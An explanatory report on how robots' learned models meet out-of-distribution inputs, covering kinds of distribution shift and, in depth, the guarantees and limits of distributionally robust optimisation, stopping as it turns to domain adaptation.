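# Distributionally robust optimisation and model adaptation for robots facing out-of-distribution inputs

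## How a robot's inputs can differ from its training data

Distributionally robust optimisation and model adaptation are two families of methods for keeping a learned model reliable when the data it receives in use differ from its training data. Any machine-learning system can face that difference, but in a robot a wrong output can misdirect an arm, a car or a drone. Engineers train a robot's models on examples collected beforehand, and the robot then receives inputs that those examples did not cover. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one so unlike the training examples that nobody can rely on the model's output. *RC-NF* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot arms, reports that vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and worded instructions into motions, still often struggle with OOD situations in real use.

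*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) examines the problem using two imagined robots. The first, which is enough to illustrate most of what can go wrong, is a drone that delivers parcels in a city. Its separate components run in a chain: perception finds obstacles, prediction estimates what other aircraft and people will do, a planner picks a route, and controllers drive the propellers. The second is a household robot arm in which a single network turns observations directly into movements.

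### What ordinary training promises

In the standard account, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out for non-specialists, there is a fixed but unknown probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the right answer for it, such as "tree". The training examples are independent draws from P. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; the simplest version is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f is its average loss over everything P can produce:

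R(f) = E( ℓ(f(x), y) ), with (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows P. What an engineer can compute is the average loss on the n training examples, the empirical risk:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which picks the model with the smallest empirical risk. A small empirical risk alone does not show that the model will predict new data well. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of measuring how much force it takes to drag objects of different weights over a rough surface. A wiggly curve through every measured point has an empirical risk of zero, but a straight line may still predict the force for the next object more accurately.

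The case for ERM depends on a link between the two averages, which generalisation bounds provide. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the usual form of these bounds, in which the true risk is not much larger than the empirical risk with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. The bound tightens with more data and loosens with a richer class of candidate models. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis, cites the classical result that, without further assumptions about P, no algorithm does better than ERM in this setting as the data grow.

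The derivation above assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution P. If the robot's inputs come from another distribution Q, the empirical risk still estimates the average loss under P, and the derivation places no limit on the loss under Q. Training can even systematically worsen performance under Q, because ERM exploits any pattern that lowers the average loss, including patterns that hold only in the training data. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose network identifies cooking utensils partly by the kitchen behind them. This helps on kitchen images but can make the network fail to recognise a pan left on a sofa.

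### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the robot encounters in use. A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and in the common kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Suppose the drone's vision model was trained on daytime images and the drone now flies at night. The correct label for a tree is the same in the dark, but the training loss never penalised wrong answers on dark images, so the model's output on them depends on how its fit to the daytime images happens to extrapolate.

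Label shift is a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector taken to a country with more pedestrians, who look much the same as those in the training data. The detector will underestimate the chance that an image patch shows a pedestrian, because it learned how common pedestrians were in the training data. Suppose 1 patch in 100 showed a pedestrian in that data, and a certain blur is nine times as likely to appear in a patch with a pedestrian as in a patch of background. By Bayes' rule, a patch with that blur has about an 8% chance of showing a pedestrian. If 1 patch in 10 shows a pedestrian in the new country, the chance is 50%.

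In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. The drone's controller may use a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next position and speed from the current ones and the motor command. As the actuators wear, the same command from the same state produces a different motion, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate. This is worse than the drone's first night flight because the old examples are now wrong as well as incomplete, so collecting more examples from unworn actuators would not help.

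Real changes seldom fit only one of these categories. A drone that starts flying at night sees darker images and probably fewer pedestrians. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and studies a family of shifts that covers both. The categories still matter because a mathematical guarantee usually has to assume one of them.

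Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can also fail on a single rare input, even when the distribution has not shifted, because its finite training set contained too few similar inputs. They therefore discuss a model's domain of competence, the region where its individual predictions can be trusted, as well as the distribution of its inputs.

### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar arrangements

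A semantic anomaly is an unfamiliar object, or a new combination of familiar objects, whose meaning changes what the robot should do. Robots fail in different ways on unfamiliar objects and on new combinations.

A robot may encounter a kind of object that was absent from its training data. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. It has no output for "neither", so it divides its probability between the two classes and may put nearly all of it on "dog". In *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detection methods based on the uncertainty or internal features of such classifiers answer the wrong question. A classifier can be confident that a picture looks more like a dog than a cat even when the picture shows neither.

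A robot may recognise every object in a scene but not have been trained on their arrangement. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, begin with an incident in which a Tesla drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights that were out of service. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the vehicle, and passengers have seen the driver-assistance system disengage in this situation. Pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards have likewise caused sudden braking. It is difficult to say which component was at fault in the truck incident, because the detector correctly identified the traffic lights and cars should in general obey them. The system did not infer that lights being transported don't control traffic. Elhafsi and colleagues observe that common driving datasets do not separate working lights from lights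 that a driver should disregard. They add that even a detector that measured its own uncertainty perfectly could report the stop sign on a billboard without treating it as unusual.

Elhafsi and colleagues use the term "semantic anomaly" only for these odd combinations, and in their driving tests they class strange objects on the road (an elephant, a boat, an aeroplane) separately. The wider sense used here covers both, since either can call for a different action. The evidence for each still has to be assessed separately, because a method that detects an elephant may well miss a stop sign in the wrong place.

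The kind of shift the truck represents depends on what counts as the input. If x is the whole scene and y the right manoeuvre, this is covariate shift, because the scene is very rare but the right response to it was always to drive on. If x is only the list of detected objects, it looks like concept shift, because "traffic light ahead" no longer bears on whether to stop. Either way, the training data contained little or nothing from which the robot could have learned the right response.

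"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no generally agreed definition either, according to Sinha and colleagues. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most research on detection uses it to mean inputs from new classes and expects models to cope with covariate shift unaided. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, whereas Sinha and colleagues use it for a change in the process that generates the data. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal separate four meanings of OOD and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. In robotics, for example, somebody might cite a good result on blurred photographs as a reason to trust a car behind that truck.

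### From a wrong output to a failed robot

Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge the whole system, whereas most machine-learning research scores only the model, by its accuracy on a test set. If a drone's detector misses a distant bird of an unknown breed, probably nothing happens. If it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. Test-set accuracy counts both misses the same. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robot arms and adds a filter to tell which departures from the expected are harmless and which may signal a failure. In the example of the truck with its traffic lights, by contrast, the detections were correct but the outcome was bad.

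Accuracy on separate images is also indirect evidence because a vision model's errors come in runs. The model typically trains on shuffled images from many trips and all weathers, while a single trip usually has one kind of weather. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in one frame out of ten, and the drone can tolerate four misses in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in any given five consecutive frames would be 1 in 100,000. But if fog causes all the misses and lasts for the whole flight, five misses in a row may be almost as common as one.

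The robot's own actions also affect what it sees next. Sinha and colleagues imagine engineers who fly the drone slowly and cautiously while they collect data on how other aircraft react to it. The engineers fit a model to those data, then rely on it to fly the drone aggressively. The other aircraft are now reacting to a kind of flying that the training data don't cover, so the model is unreliable even though nothing else has changed.

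### Policies, rewards and simulators

The same effect is strongest when a robot learns its behaviour as a whole. A policy is the function that maps a robot's observations to its actions. In imitation learning, the robot learns its policy from demonstrations, often given by a person steering it. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised training with each demonstrated observation as the input x and the demonstrator's action as the answer y.

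Suppose a cloned policy reaches for a cup and the robot's hand ends up slightly to the left of where the demonstrator's would have been. The next camera image shows a position that no demonstration contains, so the policy's output is less reliable and the hand drifts further. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, conclude that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts on the policy's outputs.

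In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can compound severely even when small disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task. Earlier theory had put the growth at polynomial at most when actions are discrete, like chess moves. The theorem describes a worst case, which Simchowitz and colleagues show can be avoided with demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states, or with more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time. Another remedy is DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as repeatedly running the learned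 policy, asking the expert for the correct action in the states it reached, adding the answers to the training data and training again.

Something other than the policy can move a robot into states unlike those in its demonstrations. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), a routine that moves the arm out of a person's way has this effect.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrated actions. The robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. A value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), three sequences of events can follow from a state, with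 returns of 5, 10 and −5. One policy leads to them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, so the state's value under that policy is 0.5. Another leads to them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, so the same state has a value of 7.5. A slippery floor can also change these percentages, so values learned in one set of conditions may be inaccurate in another.

Much of this training happens in simulation because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks equipment. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when the resulting model runs on a physical robot. Gao and colleagues report an experiment in which robots manipulated cabinets. Policies trained in an exact digital replica of the real scene succeeded every time in simulation but only 25% of the time in reality. Stronger random variation during training raised the real-world success rate to 55%. Training on a range of similar but not identical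 scenes raised it to 90%, which suggests that variety in training can matter more than an exact replica.

### Three responses

That last result is an example of preparing for shift before anyone has data from the new conditions. Distributionally robust optimisation also does this, by training for the worst case within a chosen set of distributions. A second response is adaptation, which adjusts a model using data from the new conditions. Tamang and colleagues distinguish the two by their access to that data. Adaptation has at least unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, whereas a method that prepares in advance has none.

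The remaining response leaves the model unchanged. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the model or plan looks untrustworthy, and the robot switches to a fallback, as when the drone abandons its delivery and lands. The fallback can also be unsafe, and Sinha and colleagues mention the danger of landing the drone on a busy road.

This report compares training in advance and adaptation with monitoring backed by a fallback. The three can work together, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-case training, uncertainty estimates and adaptation during use as measures against OOD inputs. Engineers usually improve a system after seeing it fail, by adding training data or adapting the model. Elhafsi and colleagues consider this unacceptable where a failure can kill someone. Their objection applies less to training in advance, if engineers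 can predict which shifts to train for.

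## What distributionally robust optimisation guarantees

The case for ERM concerns a single distribution, the one that produced the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts a set of distributions in its place. The engineer chooses this ambiguity set, U, before training, and the training problem becomes

min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q( ℓ(f(x), y) ).

For each candidate model f, distributionally robust optimisation finds the distribution Q in U under which the model's average loss is highest. It then chooses the model with the lowest worst-case average loss. Researchers often describe this as a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary responds with the most damaging distribution. The adversary is only a name for the inner maximum over Q, and the shift may have a cause that involves no attacker, such as nightfall.

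Let V be the trained model's highest average loss over the distributions in U. If the distribution the robot encounters in use is in U, the model's average loss on it cannot exceed V. How useful this guarantee is depends on which distributions U contains.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming, from which ERM derives, assumes one known distribution. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and optimises for the single worst input, which can make its decisions too cautious to be useful. Early work on DRO, beginning with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order, used sets of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so those sets contained many implausible distributions. Most recent work instead uses the set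 of distributions within a distance r, called the radius, of the training data.

### Sets that reweight the training data

The training data form an empirical distribution that gives each of n examples the weight 1/n. Another distribution over the same examples gives them weights q₁, …, qₙ. A φ-divergence measures how far the weights have moved:

D(q) = (1/n) Σ φ(n qᵢ).

Here n qᵢ is the new weight of example i divided by its old weight, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so an example whose weight stays the same adds nothing to the sum. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, which reduces the sum to Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ). Pearson's chi-squared divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)², the squared relative change in weight.

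*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the radius r is small, the adversary raises the weight of examples whose loss is above the mean and lowers the weight of the rest. For a chi-squared set, the worst-case average loss is the mean loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses. Training with such a set therefore penalises a model for uneven performance as well as for poor performance.

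Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks use to measure large losses, fits the same scheme. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It also equals the worst-case average loss when an adversary may reweight the cases, provided no weight exceeds 1/α times its original value. The corresponding φ is zero for ratios between 0 and 1/α and infinite elsewhere. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues cite a theorem that any risk measure satisfying certain axioms equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review, describes a link between divergence sets and optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

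Group DRO gives the adversary less freedom. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, have the engineer sort the training examples into groups, for instance by the time and place of collection. The adversary may change the proportions of the groups but must leave the distribution within each group alone. (The training algorithm that bears the name, and its results, come in a later section.)

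### The dual formula and a worked example

Searching over all permitted weights looks expensive, but for KL it reduces to a search over one number. When the radius r is positive, the worst-case average loss equals

min over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ log( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ) ],

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i. This dual formula follows from a general theorem that Kuhn and colleagues prove for divergence sets, which also requires that φ be continuous at 1 and that the average training loss not be minus infinity. The number λ acts as a price on divergence, and λr is the charge for the whole budget. The other term is a soft maximum of the losses. It is close to the mean when λ is large and close to the largest single loss when λ is near zero. At the best λ, the adversary's weight on example i is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), so the weights rise exponentially with the loss.

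Suppose a driving model has ten training scenes. Its loss is 0.1 on eight of them, 0.5 on another and 0.9 on the last, so the mean loss is 0.22. With a KL radius of 0.5, the best λ is about 0.35. The two terms of the formula are then 0.175 and 0.359, which add up to a worst-case average loss of 0.53.

| Permitted shifts | Weight of each scene with loss 0.1 | Weight of the scene with loss 0.5 | Weight of the scene with loss 0.9 | Weighted average loss |
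|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.5 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 28.8% | 0.40 |
| KL, radius 0.5 | 4.8% | 15.0% | 46.8% | 0.53 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |

The two radii of 0.5 are in different units, so the table does not show that KL is the stricter measure in general. In the last row, a cap of five times the original weight lets the adversary put half the total weight on each of the two hardest scenes, which gives (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7.

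The weights change during training. At each step, the computer finds the worst-case weights for the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss under those weights. In the KL case, the hardest scene has almost half of the weight at first, and less once the model has improved on it relative to the others.

The worst-case loss changes when the adversary can reweight only whole groups of scenes. Suppose five of the scenes are daytime scenes with a loss of 0.1 each, and the other five are night scenes with an average loss of 0.34. An adversary free to choose any mixture of day and night can raise the average loss to at most 0.34, because it cannot separate the two hard night scenes from the three easy ones.

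### A scene that is absent from the data

Suppose that no training scene shows anything like the truck that carries traffic lights, and that the model's loss on it would be 5. Because the truck has zero weight in the training data, the KL or chi-squared divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives it positive weight. The set therefore excludes all such distributions, whatever its radius. The truck's loss is also absent from the losses ℓᵢ in the dual formula. The numbers in the table, the training steps and the resulting model are therefore unchanged, and would be even if the loss on the truck were 5,000.

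A larger radius does not help, because it only moves more weight to the scene with a loss of 0.9. Once the KL radius reaches log 10, about 2.3, that scene has all the weight, and the worst case stays at 0.9 for any larger radius. If one scene in ten on the road were such a truck and the others resembled the training data, the average loss would be about 0.70, well above the worst case of 0.53 for the KL set with radius 0.5. The guarantee would still be true, but it would not apply to this distribution, which is outside U.

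*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives the general rule that KL sets, and chi-squared sets of the kind used here, exclude every distribution that puts probability where the reference distribution has none. Group sets have the same limit, since a group with no examples has no loss to weight.

The truck is rare but possible, so a KL ball around the true training distribution P includes distributions in which it appears. If such trucks make up one scene in a million under P, a radius of 0.5 allows distributions in which they make up about one in twenty. But training uses a sample from P. If the sample contains no such truck, the calculation provides no information about how the model performs on one or what the right response would be.

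Kuhn and colleagues show that sets built from total variation, or from the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, can include inputs outside the data. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary may move a tenth of the probability to any input. If the largest possible loss is 1, the worst case in the example is 0.31, because the adversary replaces one easy scene with one that has a loss of 1. But the adversary can always reach a loss near the maximum by pairing some image with a wrong answer. That part of the objective is about the same for every model, so it does almost nothing to train the model to handle a truck.

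### Sets that move the training data

A Wasserstein set lets the adversary move examples to new places instead of changing their weights. It needs a cost c(z, z′) for moving probability from example z′ to example z, where each z is an input together with its answer. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. The usual picture is of a pile of sand that has to take a new shape, with a charge for each grain according to how far it travels. The worst-case average loss within radius r of the training data is

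min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + (1/n) Σ max over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ c(z, zᵢ) ) ].

The term λr again accounts for the budget. Inside the sum, each training example zᵢ moves to the point z where the loss, minus λ times the distance moved, is highest. Most examples stay where they are when λ is high and move far when it is low. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for a positive radius and an upper semicontinuous loss. Upper semicontinuity is a mild condition, under which the losses at points approaching a limit point cannot tend to a value above the loss at the limit point itself.

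The truck can now affect the worst-case average. Suppose the truck scene is at distance 2 from an ordinary street scene with a loss of 0.1, and no other moves are allowed. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 5% of the total probability to truck scenes, which raises the worst-case average from 0.22 to 0.465. If the distance is 20, the adversary can move only 0.5%, and the worst case is about 0.24. A Wasserstein set can therefore include scenes that are absent from the data, but for a given radius, how much probability can move to them depends entirely on how distance is defined.

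The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the transport cost as the engineer's definition of how close two situations are, and lists a badly chosen cost among the causes of failure. The simplest choice for images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, which can count a harmless change as larger than an important one. In a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image 100 units and changes nothing that matters to a driver. Turning a black patch of 50 by 50 pixels white moves it only 50 units, though a patch of that size could hold a traffic light or a stop sign. A radius large enough to include the brighter image therefore also includes every possible content of the patch, nearly all of it meaningless.

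Many Wasserstein methods set an infinite transport cost on changing y, so an example keeps its original answer however much the adversary changes the input. Suppose the adversary starts from a street scene with a working red light, where the right answer is "stop", and alters the scene until the light is being carried on the back of a truck. The answer is still "stop", so training on that example would teach the car to stop when it shouldn't. A finite cost doesn't solve this, because the adversary would then choose whichever answer increases the model's loss most, and the data contain nothing to correct it. Wasserstein DRO suits covariate shifts in which nearby inputs have the same right answer, which is often not true of semantic anomalies.

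For simple models it is possible to see exactly what the protection consists of. Blanchet and colleagues review a theorem about linear models with standard losses, such as the logistic loss, and a cost that forbids changing the answer. Wasserstein DRO is then identical to ERM with an added penalty,

average training loss + r‖θ‖,

where ‖θ‖ is a norm of the model's coefficients θ, that is, a measure of their overall size. Statisticians had used such penalties against overfitting long before DRO gave them this interpretation. They make the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, in any direction. The set does contain inputs that nobody has observed, but the penalty depends only on the size of the coefficients, so it carries no information about trucks.

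### Distance in learned features

We can instead measure the distance between images by their meaning. A trained neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and two pictures of the same object in different styles may have similar features even if their pixels are very different.

*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) trains image classifiers this way. It combines up to three of twelve standard image edits, such as rotation and translation. The adversary adjusts the strength of the edits to raise the classifier's loss minus a penalty for moving the image away from the original in feature space. The classifier then trains on the edited images, and the cycle repeats. Zheng and colleagues prove that the underlying objective is a form of Wasserstein DRO with a penalty in place of a fixed radius.

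The gains are large on some tests. Zheng and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten MNIST digits and tested on four other digit collections, including photographs of house numbers. Average accuracy rose from 49.3% with ERM to 80.1%. An older method that also measures distance in features, but edits individual pixels, reached 54.6%, so the choice of permitted edits seems to matter at least as much as the distance. Their classifier trained on photographs of seven kinds of object averaged 64.1% on paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven, against 52.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object, the margin was much smaller (27.1% against 26.9%), and accuracy on quick line drawings was only 5.9%.

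In all these tests the classes are the same before and after the shift. The method also keeps each image's label fixed by setting an infinite cost on changing it. The results are evidence that DRO can prepare a model for a new style, but they don't show how the model would handle a new kind of object. For example, rotating and recolouring a street scene will not produce an image of a truck carrying traffic lights.

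Better features might not close the gap either. The network that produces them learned to tell apart the things in its training data, and it may give nearly the same features to two scenes that call for different actions. In the truck incident, the detector correctly identified the traffic lights on the truck. A feature that encodes "traffic light" puts working lights and transported lights close together, and an adversary that keeps the answer unchanged would again label both "stop".

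### Ambiguity sets from generative models

A generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, can also extend the ambiguity set beyond the observed inputs. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, define the set as every distribution that such a model can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a limit ε. Reconstruction loss measures how badly the model reproduces real examples. The adversary adjusts the model's parameters to produce data on which the predictor does badly. A multiplier raises the penalty on reconstruction loss when that loss exceeds ε and lowers the penalty otherwise. The predictor then trains on the generated data.

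Wen and Yang prove that the budget limits the KL divergence from the training distribution to the generated one. Ordinary KL-based DRO uses the reverse direction; this one permits new inputs. If a share m of the generated data is wholly new and the rest follows the training distribution, the divergence is −log(1 − m). A limit of 0.5 would therefore allow 39% of the data to be new, without restricting what that data contains. In practice, its content depends on what the generator can produce.

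The theory includes this dependence explicitly. Wen and Yang call a generator Γ-expressive if it can produce a distribution within Wasserstein distance Γ of any that might occur in use. The error in finding the true worst case then grows by up to Γ times the sensitivity of the loss to its input. Γ cannot be known beforehand for a semantic anomaly that nobody foresaw. A generator trained only on ordinary streets may never produce the truck, in which case Γ is large and the bound is too loose to be informative.

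In the main experiment, Wen and Yang forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, training on data from California for 2023 and 2024 and testing on earlier years and on Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Their method's average squared error was 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for KL-based DRO and 0.0342 for a Wasserstein version. Forecasting gives the method an advantage it would not have on a robot, because each generated sequence includes the next value, which is the right answer for the forecast. For a generated street scene, a person or another model would have to supply the right manoeuvre.

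### The radius and its price

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes in the size of a Wasserstein ambiguity set. At radius zero, DRO is the same as ERM. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible inputs, the set contains every distribution concentrated on a single input, and DRO becomes classical robust optimisation.

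For values in between, one approach is to choose a radius just large enough for the set to contain P with high probability, given n samples. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classical result that, for data with d > 2 dimensions, this radius should shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much for ten dimensions and infeasible for raw images. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a radius as safe but possibly pessimistic, because it doesn't account for how easy or hard the actual dataset is, and develops radii that adapt to the data. Later results avoid the dependence on dimension under extra assumptions.

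A radius chosen this way is meant to cover the error of estimating P from a sample, so it shrinks to zero as the data grow. It is not designed to cover the shift a robot meets in new conditions. Li and colleagues observe that most existing bounds are of this kind, so DRO protects more against overfitting than against a shift of fixed size.

To cover a real shift, the radius must stay as large as the shift, so whoever sets it needs to know the shift's size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists alternatives that include choosing the radius by validation and treating it as a design parameter. Validation means trying several radii and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. If those data come from the training conditions, the chosen radius will be the one that works best under those conditions, and it may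 well be too small for a later shift.

A large radius worsens average performance. The driving model from the worked example has a mean loss of 0.22. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.3 on the eight easy scenes and 0.4 on the other two. Its mean is higher, at 0.32, but its worst fifth averages 0.4 instead of 0.7, and no reweighting can take its loss above 0.4. The second model has the lower worst-case loss under both CVaR and the KL set with radius 0.5. If conditions never change, choosing it raises the robot's average loss by 0.10 without any benefit from the added robustness.

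Li and colleagues put this trade-off into a bound. Let P_S be the source distribution, from which the training data came, and P_T the target distribution, which the robot meets. The excess loss of the DRO model is the difference between its average loss under P_T and the lowest that any model in the class could achieve there. With high probability over the draw of the training data, it is at most

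L × (distance from P_T to the ball) + Λ_r + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error.

The ball contains all distributions within Wasserstein distance r of P_S, and L is the fastest rate at which any model's loss can change with distance. The first term falls as r grows and reaches zero once the ball contains P_T. Λ_r grows with r and is the amount by which the worst case in the ball exceeds the ordinary average loss for the model that is best on the source. J_S and J_T are the lowest average losses achievable in the two conditions, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region, that the loss is bounded, and that L is finite.

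The corresponding bound for ERM has no Λ_r, but it multiplies L by the full distance from P_S to P_T. Suppose that L is 2, the distance is 0.3, and the loss of the model that is best on the source rises by only 0.5 per unit of distance. The shift then adds 0.6 to the ERM bound. With a radius of 0.2, the corresponding terms in the DRO bound total 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the uncovered distance and 0.1 from Λ_r. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove a smaller loss. In a small example from Li and colleagues, DRO makes the same decision as ERM for every radius below 1.

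### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Similarly, Hu and colleagues proved that, for classifiers in general, the solution to DRO with divergence sets can be the classifier that is best for the training distribution, which is what ERM is meant to find.

Their first theorem concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Since all errors have the same loss, the adversary raises their weights equally, and the worst case depends only on how many there are. With a chi-squared radius of 0.5, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case rate of 31%, and one with a 20% error rate has a worst-case rate of 48%. As long as the worst case is below 100%, a classifier with a lower ordinary error also has a lower worst-case error, so DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM.

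In practice, training replaces the 0–1 loss with a smoother one, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers these losses under strong assumptions: the divergence function φ is differentiable, the model can represent any function, and the training distribution is known exactly. Under these assumptions, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. A further theorem drops the last two assumptions but covers only models with a single numerical output. It shows that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily.

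With limited data and a limited model, the two methods can produce different classifiers, but DRO's may be worse. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers. If the scene with a loss of 0.9 in the worked example was hard only because somebody labelled it wrongly, KL-based DRO gives almost half the weight to a mislabelled scene. When Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets using linear models, divergence-based DRO had a higher average error than ERM on every dataset.

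The theorems assume that the adversary can reweight each example separately, so they do not hold when it can only reweight whole groups. On a dataset of census records, grouping the examples by class cut the error under the worst permitted change in class proportions from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On a set of satellite images, the same approach raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case error unchanged at about 39.5%. An engineer can therefore make DRO useful by adding structure such as groups, but that structure has to match a weakness that training can correct.

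The first theorem treats all errors as equal, as test-set accuracy does. This matters for robots because the ranking can change if the loss reflects the damage each error causes. In regression, the output is a number such as a distance, and training usually minimises the same loss that the test measures. Hu and colleagues accept that DRO may give real robustness in this case, though outliers remain a danger.

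### The exact guarantee and its conditions

If the distribution in use belongs to U, and V is a true upper bound on the inner maximum for the finished model, then the model's average loss in use is at most V. This guarantee holds even if training did not find the best model. It is deterministic for a fixed ball around the training data, but becomes probabilistic when the engineer wants the ball to contain P, or a shifted version of P, and has only a sample from which to place its centre.

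Nobody can confirm from the training data alone that the distribution in use belongs to U. Li and colleagues cite a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so their comparisons assume some knowledge of the shift's size or direction.

With deep networks, the bound V is also in doubt. Wen and Yang note that exact reformulations of Wasserstein DRO rely on convexity assumptions that deep learning typically violates. In practice, methods search for the worst inputs by gradient steps, which can stop at a local maximum, so the computed value may be lower than the true worst case. The trained model may still be more robust than an ordinary one, but this has to be shown by testing.

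The guarantee also covers only an average. *Wasserstein Penalisation as an Endogenous Breadth Constraint in Penalised Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) observes that existing guarantees bound the value of a decision, or a proxy for it, without determining what the chosen portfolio contains. Similarly, if a robot's loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a bound of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per hundred trials but does not indicate which trials will fail, so all the crashes could involve the same kind of object.

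Finally, the ambiguity set has to allow for the robot's own influence on its inputs. A new policy may reach states outside a ball around those in the old data, even when the surroundings are unchanged. Robust reinforcement learning, the subject of a later section, therefore places the ambiguity set around the environment's dynamics.

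## What domain adaptation guarantees

The radius of an ambiguity set is a guess about how far conditions will move. Domain adaptation replaces part of that guess with data the robot has collected in the new conditions. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the engineer has labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled inputs from the target domain, where the model has to work. For example, a drone may collect thousands of dark images in one night of flying, with none of the trees labelled. Those images show how p(x) has changed, but because they have no labels, any guarantee requires an assumption about p(y | x).

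### Importance weighting

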